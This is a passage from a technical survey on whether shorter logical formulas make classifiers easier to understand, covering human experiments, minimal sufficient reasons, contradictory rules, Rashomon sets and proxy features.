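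| II | a and b are both present or both absent | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| III | a and c are absent, or c is present without b | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| IV | at most one feature is present | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| V | a is present exactly when b and c both are | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| VI | an even number of features is present | 10 | 10 | 4 |

Feldman's counts match the order of difficulty exactly. However, Goodwin and Johnson-Laird note in *The acquisition of Boolean concepts* that some of his formulas were not the shortest. Feldman had shortened them with approximate methods and wrote rule III as (¬a ∧ ¬(b ∧ c)) ∨ (a ∧ ¬b ∧ c), which has six literals. The formula (¬a ∧ ¬c) ∨ (¬b ∧ c) is true of the same four combinations with only four literals. On the corrected counts, rules II and III tie, although people find III harder, and rules III, IV and V no longer tie. According to Goodwin and Johnson-Laird, the correct lengths predict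 difficulty much less well than Feldman's.

They propose counting *mental models* instead, the combinations a person has to keep in mind after dropping irrelevant features. If a disease occurs with fever and rash, with or without a headache, the headache is irrelevant and two combinations become one. The number of models explains 57% of the variation in Feldman's data. For the six rules in the table, this number equals the number of groups in the shortest DNF, so it resembles a count of rules more than a count of literals. Feldman's concepts had at most four features, so they cannot test Yu and colleagues' objection that a count of rules ignores how long each rule is. Counting models also predicts that rules II and III are equally hard, so it does not fit the 1961 order exactly either.

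People rarely think in the shortest possible formulas. In another experiment, participants worked out which positions of three switches turned on a light, and only 2% of their descriptions were minimal. Many used more than "and", "or" and "not". One participant wrote that the light comes on when the switches are "all on or all off". A formula for this takes six literals, since each switch has to appear both on and off. Every theory that Goodwin and Johnson-Laird review predicts that the concept is hard, but people found it easy because ordinary language has a short phrase for it.

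A rule's difficulty depends on earlier experience as well as on its length. Abriola, Tano and colleagues (2021), in *A logical framework to study concept-learning biases*, gave 100 people sets of examples that fitted two different rules on separate features, such as "p₁ or p₂" and "p₃ and p₄". They then used new examples that fitted only one of the rules to see which one each person had found. The rules that people had learned in earlier rounds biased which features they attended to.

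These results have limited bearing on solver-made classifiers, because the solver finds the rule and the reader only has to apply it. But people can also misread a rule they are given. Goodwin and Johnson-Laird describe an experiment in which most participants listed a red square as an instance of "It's red and it's square, or else it's red". It is not one, because "or else" allows only one of the two parts to be true, and a red square makes both true. The description is equivalent to "red and not square", which is shorter and probably harder to misread.

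### Predicting what a model will answer

Huysmans and colleagues (2011) were among the first to test whether people understand smaller classifiers better. According to Fürnkranz and colleagues, people answered questions about larger models more slowly, less accurately and with less confidence, although the link to model size was weaker in parts of the study. Piltaver and colleagues (2016) found a clear relationship between the complexity of decision trees and how well people could use them for tasks such as classifying a case and explaining a classification.

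*Multi-Value Rule Sets* (Wang, 2017) reports the closest test of whether people understand shorter formulas better. Wang gave 66 students rule-based models from five learning programs, all trained to predict whether credit card customers would default. Each student saw one model from each program and used it to predict the outcome for two customers. The models were about equally accurate, so large differences in accuracy could not explain differences in how students used them. The table lists the programs from fastest to slowest for students to use, except that Wang does not rank Ripper and CBA against each other.

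| Program | Conditions | Different features | Model accuracy | Students' results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MARS | 10 | 5 | 82% | fastest, among the most accurate |
| BRS | 17 | 8 | 81% | slightly slower, among the most accurate |
| SBRL (ordered list) | 15 | 10 | 82% | slower again, least accurate |
| Ripper | 23 | 12 | 82% | more than twice as slow as MARS |
| CBA | 35 | 6 | 80% | more than twice as slow as MARS |

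The two largest models were the slowest to use, as expected if shorter formulas are easier to understand. But students were slower and made more mistakes with SBRL than with BRS, even though SBRL had fewer conditions. Wang suggests that SBRL's "else if" chain was the reason, since the other four models had unordered rules. The comparison also favours MARS, Wang's own program, because a MARS condition that lists several values, such as four American states, still counts as one.

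Wang compared finished programs, so their size varied along with their other properties. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), Lage, Chen and colleagues instead wrote decision sets by hand and changed one property at a time. Their rules described the tastes or the medical treatment of imaginary aliens, so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge. Participants predicted a recommendation, checked whether a given recommendation was right, or decided whether changing one fact would change the recommendation. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people online and analysed the 367 who passed the practice questions and did not take unusually long over any answer.

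The table gives the estimated change in response time, in seconds, for correct answers.

| Change to the decision set | Medical version | Recipe version |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.2 | +1.0 |
| One more term in each line's outcome | +2.4 | +1.6 |
| One more defined concept | +6.0 | +5.9 |
| Concepts written out in place instead of named | −13.0 | −7.9 |
| One more appearance of each input condition | +1.9 | +0.9 |

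Readers took eight or nine seconds longer with ten lines than with two, and about 24 seconds longer with five concepts than with one. The effects of concepts were statistically significant in both the recipe and medical versions, while the effect of repeated conditions was not significant in either. Judging by the published p-values, the effects of lines and terms were significant only in the medical version, although the paper's text says it was the recipe version.

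None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues think the effects appeared in response time instead because they had told participants to put accuracy before speed. Excluding people who failed the practice questions probably also hid some mistakes. So their experiment is evidence that people use smaller models faster, but not that they make fewer mistakes with them. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2017), whom they cite, did find that people predicted the output of longer models of house prices less accurately.

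Learners that invent relations can produce much shorter programs, but the reader then has to look up the definitions. Lage and colleagues found that people were faster when the same condition was written out wherever it was needed, even though this made the lines longer. They suggest that separate definitions may make a decision set harder to scan. The name may matter too, since Schmid and colleagues (2016) found that intermediate concepts people recognise can sometimes speed up prediction. Muggleton and colleagues (2018) tested learned programs by asking people to apply them to new problems and to give the learned concepts meaningful names. Readers also have to find a meaningful name for an invented relation.

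### Checking claims and finding errors

To answer a question about a whole model, a reader has to know which parts apply to which cases. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, tested this on 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning. The students answered five questions about each of two summaries of a black box that predicted diabetes risk: a decision tree with 31 nodes, drawn as a diagram, and a much shorter decision list, written as an if-then-else program.

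The students answered more accurately with the tree (p = 0.02). On a question that required them to see that only the first three lines of the list mattered for patients taking arthritis medication, 65% were right, compared with 91% on the corresponding question about the tree. A reader can follow one branch of a tree and ignore the rest, but has to keep all the earlier lines of a list in mind. The difference in layout may also have contributed. A second comparison, between a 15-node tree and a smaller decision set for balancing a pole on a cart, showed no significant difference.

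According to Lage and colleagues, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2016) also found that people described a model's behaviour faster and more accurately from decision sets than from decision lists. But the smallest perfect decision lists in Yu and colleagues' benchmarks were on average less than half the size of the smallest decision sets, so choosing between the two forms by size alone would usually select the list, which people seem to find harder to use.

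Bastani and colleagues also describe a physician finding an error by examining their tree. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the tree assigned a low risk of diabetes to those with certain other diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection. The physician knew of no link between these diagnoses and diabetes, and suggested that the patients had recently seen a doctor, who may have advised them on how to lower their risk. The data supported this, since patients in that group with no earlier visits had a higher risk than those with one. Anyone who used the model to target prevention would therefore pass over patients whose risk was low only because a doctor was already helping them.

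This branch lies well below the root, and a tree with only three or four questions would probably not have included it. A shorter summary of a black box can therefore hide the black box's errors. If the short model replaces the black box, however, the patterns it leaves out cannot affect its predictions, and its remaining errors are easier to spot. The three-symbol formula for the bank data, which used the length of the phone call, is an example. Both cases are anecdotes, and neither shows how often readers catch mistakes in short and long models.

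### Judging whether a rule is plausible

Evidence against the premise comes mainly from studies that ask people which model they prefer. Kononenko (1993) found that medical experts considered the rules of a decision tree learner too short and rejected them, preferring explanations from naive Bayes that showed a weight for every feature. Allahyari and Lavesson (2011) asked 100 students to compare pairs of models. The students rated larger models as more understandable on data about labour agreements, but smaller ones on data about contact lenses. Allahyari and Lavesson attribute the difference to prior knowledge, since they expected the students to know something about employment but little about fitting lenses.

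Fürnkranz and colleagues ran a larger test, with five experiments that collected 2,958 judgments from 390 online workers in the United States, Britain and Canada. In the first experiment, participants saw a short and a long rule that covered a similar number of cases, and judged which was more plausible. In a typical pair from the mushroom data, the short rule, "poisonous if it smells foul", covers 2,160 mushrooms, and the long rule, with five conditions on the veil, gills, bruising, ring and stalk, covers 2,192. All the mushrooms covered by either rule are poisonous. The results are rank correlations, which are positive if people tended to prefer the longer rule.

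| Topic | Rule pairs | Judgments | Correlation | Correlation after a test on "and" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents by country | 80 | 408 | 0.05 | – |
| Quality of life in cities | 36 | 184 | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Film ratings | 32 | 160 | −0.01 | – |
| Mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 | 0.28 |

People significantly preferred longer rules for cities and mushrooms, and had no clear preference on the other two topics.

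Some of the preference for long rules comes from misreading "and". In ordinary speech "friends and colleagues" usually means both groups together, while in a rule it means only the people who are both. On the ordinary reading, an extra condition makes a rule broader instead of narrower. Fürnkranz and colleagues repeated the experiment with added test questions in which one rule's conditions could not all be true at once. The share of workers who failed the entry quiz rose from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms. Among those who passed, the preference for longer rules disappeared for cities but remained for mushrooms. The workers had good records on earlier tasks, so the general public may also misread "and" in a formula.

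Another experiment added statistics to the rules about films. One rule predicted a bad rating for all English-language films and was right for 518 of 995, or 52%. A longer rule covered only those released in 2010 and was right for 29 of 55, or 53%. Across all the pairs of rules, people favoured those with a higher percentage (correlation 0.24), but their preferences were not significantly correlated with the number of cases (−0.08). Longer rules tend to have higher percentages based on fewer cases, so printing the training accuracy beside each rule may lead readers to favour rules that overfit.

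People may also find a model plausible without using it well. Lage and colleagues cite Bussone and colleagues (2015), who found that overly detailed explanations from a medical decision system increased trust but also made people rely on it too much. A long rule that a doctor finds plausible might therefore make the doctor less likely to question it.

### A readability score fitted to people's answers

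Researchers can measure readability by asking people questions about formulas and fitting a score to the answers, rather than assuming that size measures it. Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020) did this for arithmetic formulas in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*. They generated 1,000 random formulas and collected 2,672 answers from 334 people. Half of the questions asked for a formula's approximate value or its graph. The others asked about its behaviour, such as whether it stays within bounds as x varies from −1 to 1. Participants also rated their confidence in each answer.

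Virgolin and colleagues grouped formulas with similar properties and multiplied each group's share of correct answers by its average confidence. They then fitted a weighted sum to the 73 groups that had at least ten answers:

score = 79.1 − 0.2 × symbols − 0.5 × operations − 3.4 × non-arithmetic operations − 4.5 × direct nestings of non-arithmetic operations

Non-arithmetic operations include sine and cosine. The formula (5x + 1) / cos(y − 3.14) has ten symbols, five operations and one cosine, so its score is 79.1 − 2 − 2.5 − 3.4 = 71.2. The formula sin(cos(x)) has three symbols but scores lower, at 66.2, because it has two non-arithmetic operations, one directly inside the other. Adding "+ x" to a formula lowers the score by 0.9, and wrapping it in a sine lowers it by at least 4.1.

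Size has the smallest weight per unit, but this understates its effect, because every operation also adds to the number of symbols. The score is also rough. It explained a little over half of the variation in groups left out of the fitting, and its predictions were off by 26% on average. Virgolin and colleagues then used the score instead of the symbol count in a program that searches for formulas fitting numerical data. At the same position between accuracy and readability, the new formulas were at least as accurate, and Virgolin and colleagues describe them as "arguably more interpretable".

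The weights do not carry over to logic because the survey did not test "and" or "not", but the method would. Researchers could ask people to evaluate logical formulas and use the answers to estimate separate weights for literals, negations, nesting and changes between "and" and "or". A MaxSAT solver could then minimise the weighted score instead of the number of literals.

### How much a proof of minimality helps the reader

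People predict a model's answers faster when its formula is shorter, as long as the models being compared have the same form. The evidence on whether they also make fewer mistakes is mixed, and they do not judge short rules to be more plausible. Differences in size have to be fairly large to matter. A reader would certainly notice the difference between a greedy learner's dozens of literals and the handful that MLIC sometimes needed. But each extra line adds only about one second, so a solver's proof that no formula is even one literal shorter saves the reader almost no time. The proof is useful for other reasons, such as showing that a table has no short perfect formula.

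The premise also remains untested for the formulas that solvers produce. Lage and colleagues wrote their decision sets by hand, and the models in Wang's and Bastani's studies came from learners that do not prove their results minimal. The participants were mostly students and online workers, whereas the people meant to read these formulas are doctors, judges and loan officers. Kononenko's medical experts come closest to that group, and they wanted more features.

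## What formula size leaves out

Experiments with readers can test whether a short formula is interpretable. Logical analysis of the formulas can also help, because it reveals some of what size fails to measure. The table of eight items is large enough to show most of what this analysis reveals.

### Explaining one case

An applicant who asks why the bank refused a loan needs only the part of the model that decided the case. Yu and colleagues therefore define an *explanation size* for each case. In a decision set, this is the length of the matching rule, counting its literals and its class label. If several matching rules agree, it is their average length. If rules for different classes match, it is the sum of the averages for each class, and if no rule matches, it is the size of the whole decision set. In a decision list, the reader also has to know why the earlier rules did not apply, so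 explanation size includes every literal up to and including the first matching rule, plus one label.

The table shows this measure for three classifiers of the eight items: the smallest decision set, Yu and colleagues' list, and the shortest list.

| Items | Decision set | List of Yu and colleagues | Shortest list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3, 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 5, 6 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
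| 7, 8 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Average explanation | 2.8 | 3.25 | 3.5 |
| Total size | 11 | 7 | 6 |

Smaller models have longer explanations on average. The benchmarks of Yu and colleagues show the same pattern for perfect models. The decision lists were smaller than the smallest decision sets, but their explanations averaged 6.9 literals, compared with 3.3 for the sets.

Among sparse models the order reversed, with explanations averaging 2.1 literals for lists and 3.4 for sets. This is probably because the sparse lists averaged only 2.4 literals in total, so even their last rule had a short explanation. A sparse decision set can also leave a case without a matching rule, and the whole set then counts as the explanation. Each sparse average covers only the problems that program solved, so the two averages are not based on the same set of problems.

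### Conditions that a case does not need

This measure counts too much for decision lists. The shortest list is "if A then 1, else if ¬B ∧ C then 1, else 0". For item 7, the measure counts A, ¬B, C and a label, but item 7 has neither A nor C, and those two facts are enough to classify it as 0.

A *minimal sufficient reason* is a set of the case's feature values that guarantees the classifier's answer whatever the other features are, and that loses this guarantee if any value is removed. Under A ∨ (C ∧ ¬B), item 7 has the reason "no A and no C". Item 1 has two reasons, "A" and "C without B". The second is longer but still minimal, because neither C nor the absence of B is enough alone.

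People usually take the path through a decision tree as the explanation of its answer. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, show that such paths often contain conditions that the answer does not need. One of their examples, from a textbook, predicts whether someone reads an email:

- If the email is long, the person skips it.
- If it is short and starts a new thread, the person reads it.
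- If it is short and a follow-up, the person reads it when the author is known and skips it otherwise.

The path for a short follow-up from a known author has three conditions. "Short" and "known author" are enough to predict that the person reads the email, because the person also reads short emails that start a new thread. Still, no smaller tree computes the same function, because this one has only three questions and all three features affect the answer.

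The two trees for the eight items differ in the same way, even though both have seven nodes. In the tree that starts with A, items 5 and 6 follow the path "no A, no B, C" when "no B, C" is enough, and items 7 and 8 follow "no A, no B, no C" when "no A, no C" is enough. In the tree that starts with B, every condition on every path is necessary.

For some functions, every decision tree has paths that test more features than are needed to explain the output. For example, a classifier might output "yes" if at least one of ten features is present. A tree must test these features one after another, because the absence of one feature doesn't determine the output. If the only feature present in a row is the last one tested, the row's path includes all ten tests, even though that feature alone is a sufficient reason for the "yes".

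Izza and colleagues examined published trees from programs that search for optimal sparse trees and found that 55% to 75% of the paths contained unneeded conditions. One of these trees, for tic-tac-toe boards, has a path with five conditions on the centre and the four corners, but two of them, an X at the top right and an X at the bottom right, are enough to determine the tree's answer. They also used a commercial program to train trees of at most six levels on a range of public datasets. The share of paths with unneeded conditions ranged from none to 86%, and was above 20% on most of the datasets.

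Removing the unneeded conditions is easy for a tree. The program compares the path with every path that ends in a different class and lists the features on which they contradict each other. The reason must include at least one feature from each comparison. In the email tree, the path for long emails contradicts the three-condition path only on length, and the path for follow-ups from unknown authors contradicts it only on the author, so the reason must keep length and author but can drop "follow-up". The procedure took a few thousandths of a second per path.

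Answer set programming can also find the reason for a classification. In *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming* (Takemura, Otani and Inoue, 2026), the solver can mark a condition as free, which means a case may take either branch there. It frees as many conditions as it can without making both classes reachable, and the remaining conditions are the reason. Users can add their own preferences, such as a preference for features the applicant can verify.

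According to *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva, 2025), finding a minimal sufficient reason for a decision list is NP-hard in general. A reader can find one mentally when the list has three rules, but not when it has dozens. Decision lists gave the smallest perfect models in the benchmarks, but their reasons are also the hardest to extract.

### Explaining a "no"

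To explain why the formula A ∨ (C ∧ ¬B) returns "no", one needs its negation, (¬A ∧ B) ∨ (¬A ∧ ¬C). This negation is short, but the negations of other formulas can be long.

*Interpretable DNFs* (Cooper, Bousdira and Carbonnel, 2025) shows that every answer of a classifier, "yes" or "no", has a minimal sufficient reason of at most k features exactly when the classifier and its negation can both be written as k-DNFs. A k-DNF is a DNF whose groups each have at most k literals. If both k-DNFs exist, any group that is true of a case is enough to fix the answer, so some or all of that group is a minimal reason. Conversely, if every answer has such a reason, joining the reasons for all the "yes" cases with "or" gives a k-DNF for the classifier, and joining those for the "no" cases gives one for its negation.

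For the eight items, k is 2. The smallest decision set has four rules, which are the two groups of the formula and the two groups of its negation. It is therefore larger than the formula, but it contains a ready-made reason for every answer.

Literals and reasons can rank classifiers in opposite orders:

| Classifier | Literals | Features that explain a "yes" | Features that explain a "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
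| A ∨ (C ∧ ¬B) | 3 | 1 or 2 | 2 |
| At least one of five features | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| At least one complete pair out of four pairs | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| At least three of five features | 15 | 3 | 3 |
| Odd number out of four features | 16 | 4 | 4 |

A bank that wants to justify every decision with at most three features should prefer the 15-literal checklist to the five-literal "or".

Size still limits how long an explanation needs to be. Fixing all the features in a formula fixes its answer, so a formula with three literals never needs a reason with more than three features. Conversely, Cooper and colleagues prove that if every answer has a reason of at most k features, the classifier has a DNF with at most kᵏ groups (27 for k = 3), however many columns the table has. A very short formula therefore guarantees short explanations, but among formulas of moderate length, the number of literals is a poor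 guide to explanation length.

A solver could minimise k instead of the number of literals. Cooper and colleagues took a step toward this with a simple heuristic that learns one family of DNFs whose answers all have short reasons. They compared it with greedy decision trees of the same maximum depth on 11 datasets. Accuracy was mostly similar, but with a limit of six, the trees classified 92.3% of the tic-tac-toe test boards correctly and the DNFs at most 79.4%. The comparison did not include optimal formulas or optimal trees.

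A refused applicant may also ask why somebody similar was accepted. In *Why this and not that?*, Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues (2025) treat this question as an optimisation problem and solve examples with answer set programming. The answer gives a reason for each outcome, and the two reasons share as much as possible. For items 4 and 5 and the formula A ∨ (C ∧ ¬B), the shared part is that both items have C but not A, and the difference is that only item 4 has B. The general problem is probably harder than NP-complete problems, but it stays small when the formula has only a few literals.

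### Rules that contradict each other

Two rules of a decision set *overlap* if some row matches both. Overlap is harmless when both rules predict the same class, as on item 1. If they predict different classes, a row that matches both gets conflicting predictions.

The rules in a perfect decision set do not contradict each other on the training rows, but they may on other rows. The four smallest decision sets for the eight items differ only in their rules for class 0, and only one gives a clear answer for all 32 possible rows.

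| Rules for class 0 | Rows with contradictory rules | Rows that match no rule |
|---|---|---|
| ¬A ∧ ¬C; ¬A ∧ B | 0 | 0 |
| ¬A ∧ ¬C; B ∧ C | 4 | 0 |
| ¬A ∧ ¬C; B ∧ ¬D | 4 | 2 |
| ¬B ∧ ¬C; ¬A ∧ B | 4 | 0 |

A solver that minimises only size may return any of them.

Siala and colleagues measured how common such contradictions are in rules from two widely used programs, Orange and Boomer. About half of all pairs of Orange rules for different classes could match the same case, as could about 99% of such pairs from Boomer. Boomer produces overlaps by design because its rules vote, and neither program minimises size. The figures show how often rules in large collections contradict each other, but they are little evidence about the small sets that solvers find.

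Siala and colleagues also look for redundancy. A condition is redundant if dropping it changes nothing. For example, if only adults have a salary, "older than 10" is redundant in a rule that already requires one. A rule is redundant if the other rules for its class cover all its cases. A model proven to be of minimal size has neither kind of redundancy, because dropping the redundant part would give a smaller model with the same answers. It can still contain contradictions, as the table shows.

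If no rules contradict each other, no condition is redundant, and every row matches some rule, then any rule that matches a row is a minimal sufficient reason for that row's class, and a reader can find one without a program. The first decision set in the table meets all three requirements. In the second, the rule B ∧ C for class 0 matches item 4 but is not a sufficient reason, because a row with A, B and C also matches the rule for class 1.

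It is simple to make the search return only sets without contradictions. Two rules over yes/no features can never match the same row if one contains a literal and the other its negation, so the encoding can require such a pair for every two rules of different classes. For the eight items this does not increase the size, as the first set is no larger than the others. Siala and colleagues also add facts about the world as clauses, such as "nobody unemployed earns more than 50,000", and ignore overlaps on rows that these clauses make impossible.

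### One row fewer, another formula

A single item can determine which formula is smallest. The table gives the smallest perfect formula, in symbols, after removing one of the eight items.

| Item removed | Smallest perfect formula | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| None | A ∨ (C ∧ ¬B) | 6 |
| 2 | C ∧ ¬B | 4 |
| 4 | A ∨ C | 3 |
| 5 | A ∨ (C ∧ D) | 5 |

Removing any of the other five items leaves A ∨ (C ∧ ¬B) among the smallest formulas that fit. Removing item 2 drops feature A from the formula and changes the class of 12 of the 32 possible rows, so new cases may be classified differently.

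A single row has less effect on the formula when the table is larger, but the formulas that solvers find still vary between samples. On the heart disease data, the feature-selection method of Jaakkola and colleagues returned its "at least two of three" formula in only two of ten training splits, even though any two of the training sets share eight ninths of their rows.

The data may also leave several models equally good. With one error allowed, A ∨ C and C ∧ ¬B both classify seven of the eight items correctly using two literals. A solver that minimises literals may return either one with a valid proof of minimality. The two formulas classify 16 of the 32 possible rows differently, so whether an applicant gets the loan could depend on which formula the solver found first.

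Researchers call the collection of all models within a small margin of the best one the *Rashomon set*, after the effect that Rudin describes for noisy data. A formula from a large Rashomon set is one of many acceptable summaries of the data. Readers who see only that formula may conclude that only its features matter, when a formula with different features would have done about as well.

A solver can at least find other formulas of the same size and accuracy by excluding each one it finds and searching again, as in the method that lists rules one by one. A loan officer could then reject a formula that relies on an odd feature and use an equally good one. Greedy learners return a single model without showing how many others are as good. The solver's list may be very long, however, and somebody has to choose from it.

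### Proxies and unreadable features

A short formula shows which features the classifier uses, but not why those features go with the label. The bank-marketing formula that relied on the length of a phone call was easy to read but useless for choosing whom to phone. An applicant refused because of a negative account balance could borrow money for a day and get a different answer without becoming any more able to repay. A minimal sufficient reason has the same limit, because it explains the classifier's answer and not the actual outcome.

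Minimising size can even favour misleading features. Suppose people fail to repay exactly when they have a low income and high debts, and living in a certain district matches this combination for 97% of applicants. The correct formula has two literals and makes no errors. "Does not live in the district" has one literal and is wrong for 3% of applicants. If each literal adds the same penalty as errors on 5% of the examples, the solver returns the district formula. If most of the district's residents belong to one ethnic group, a lender using this formula will refuse that group far more often than others, even though the table has no column for ethnicity. The district is then a *proxy*, a feature that stands in for another.

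Formula length also doesn't measure how easy the features are to understand. The usual formula for the colon tissue data has only two literals, but both concern gene activity, so only a specialist could judge whether the formula makes sense. A formula over the brightness of single pixels, or over a score from another black box, would be similarly hard to judge.

A reader can inspect the whole of a short formula. Nobody can find a proxy by reading several hundred trees, but a district used in a short formula is easy to see. However, only readers who already know who lives there can recognize it as a proxy.

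Another reply is that users can add constraints to the encoding. In the decision-set encoding of Yu and colleagues, s(j,r) means that feature r is at position j, and t(j) means that the feature there is positive. Adding the clause ¬s(j,A) for every position j keeps feature A out of the model. When the solver is learning rules that grant a loan, adding ¬s(j,r) ∨ t(j) for every j ensures that feature r, say a high income, never counts against an applicant. The solver then finds the smallest model that obeys these clauses. If the smallest model without them is also proved minimal, the difference in size shows how much larger the constraints make the model.

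Excluding A raises the minimum formula size for the eight items from three literals to five, for example with (C ∧ ¬B) ∨ (B ∧ D ∧ E). Such a ban may achieve little, because other features can together replace the excluded one. Here, B ∧ D ∧ E is true of only one of the eight items, item 2, which is also the only item for which the original formula needed A.

A constraint on outcomes is harder to evade. MaxSAT and integer-programming solvers can cap the difference between two groups' acceptance rates, because the cap is a linear inequality over the predictions for the training examples. The cap requires a column that records each person's group, even if the formula is not allowed to use it, and it applies only to the training data. No constraint can make an unreadable feature readable, so someone has to replace or remove such features before the search starts.
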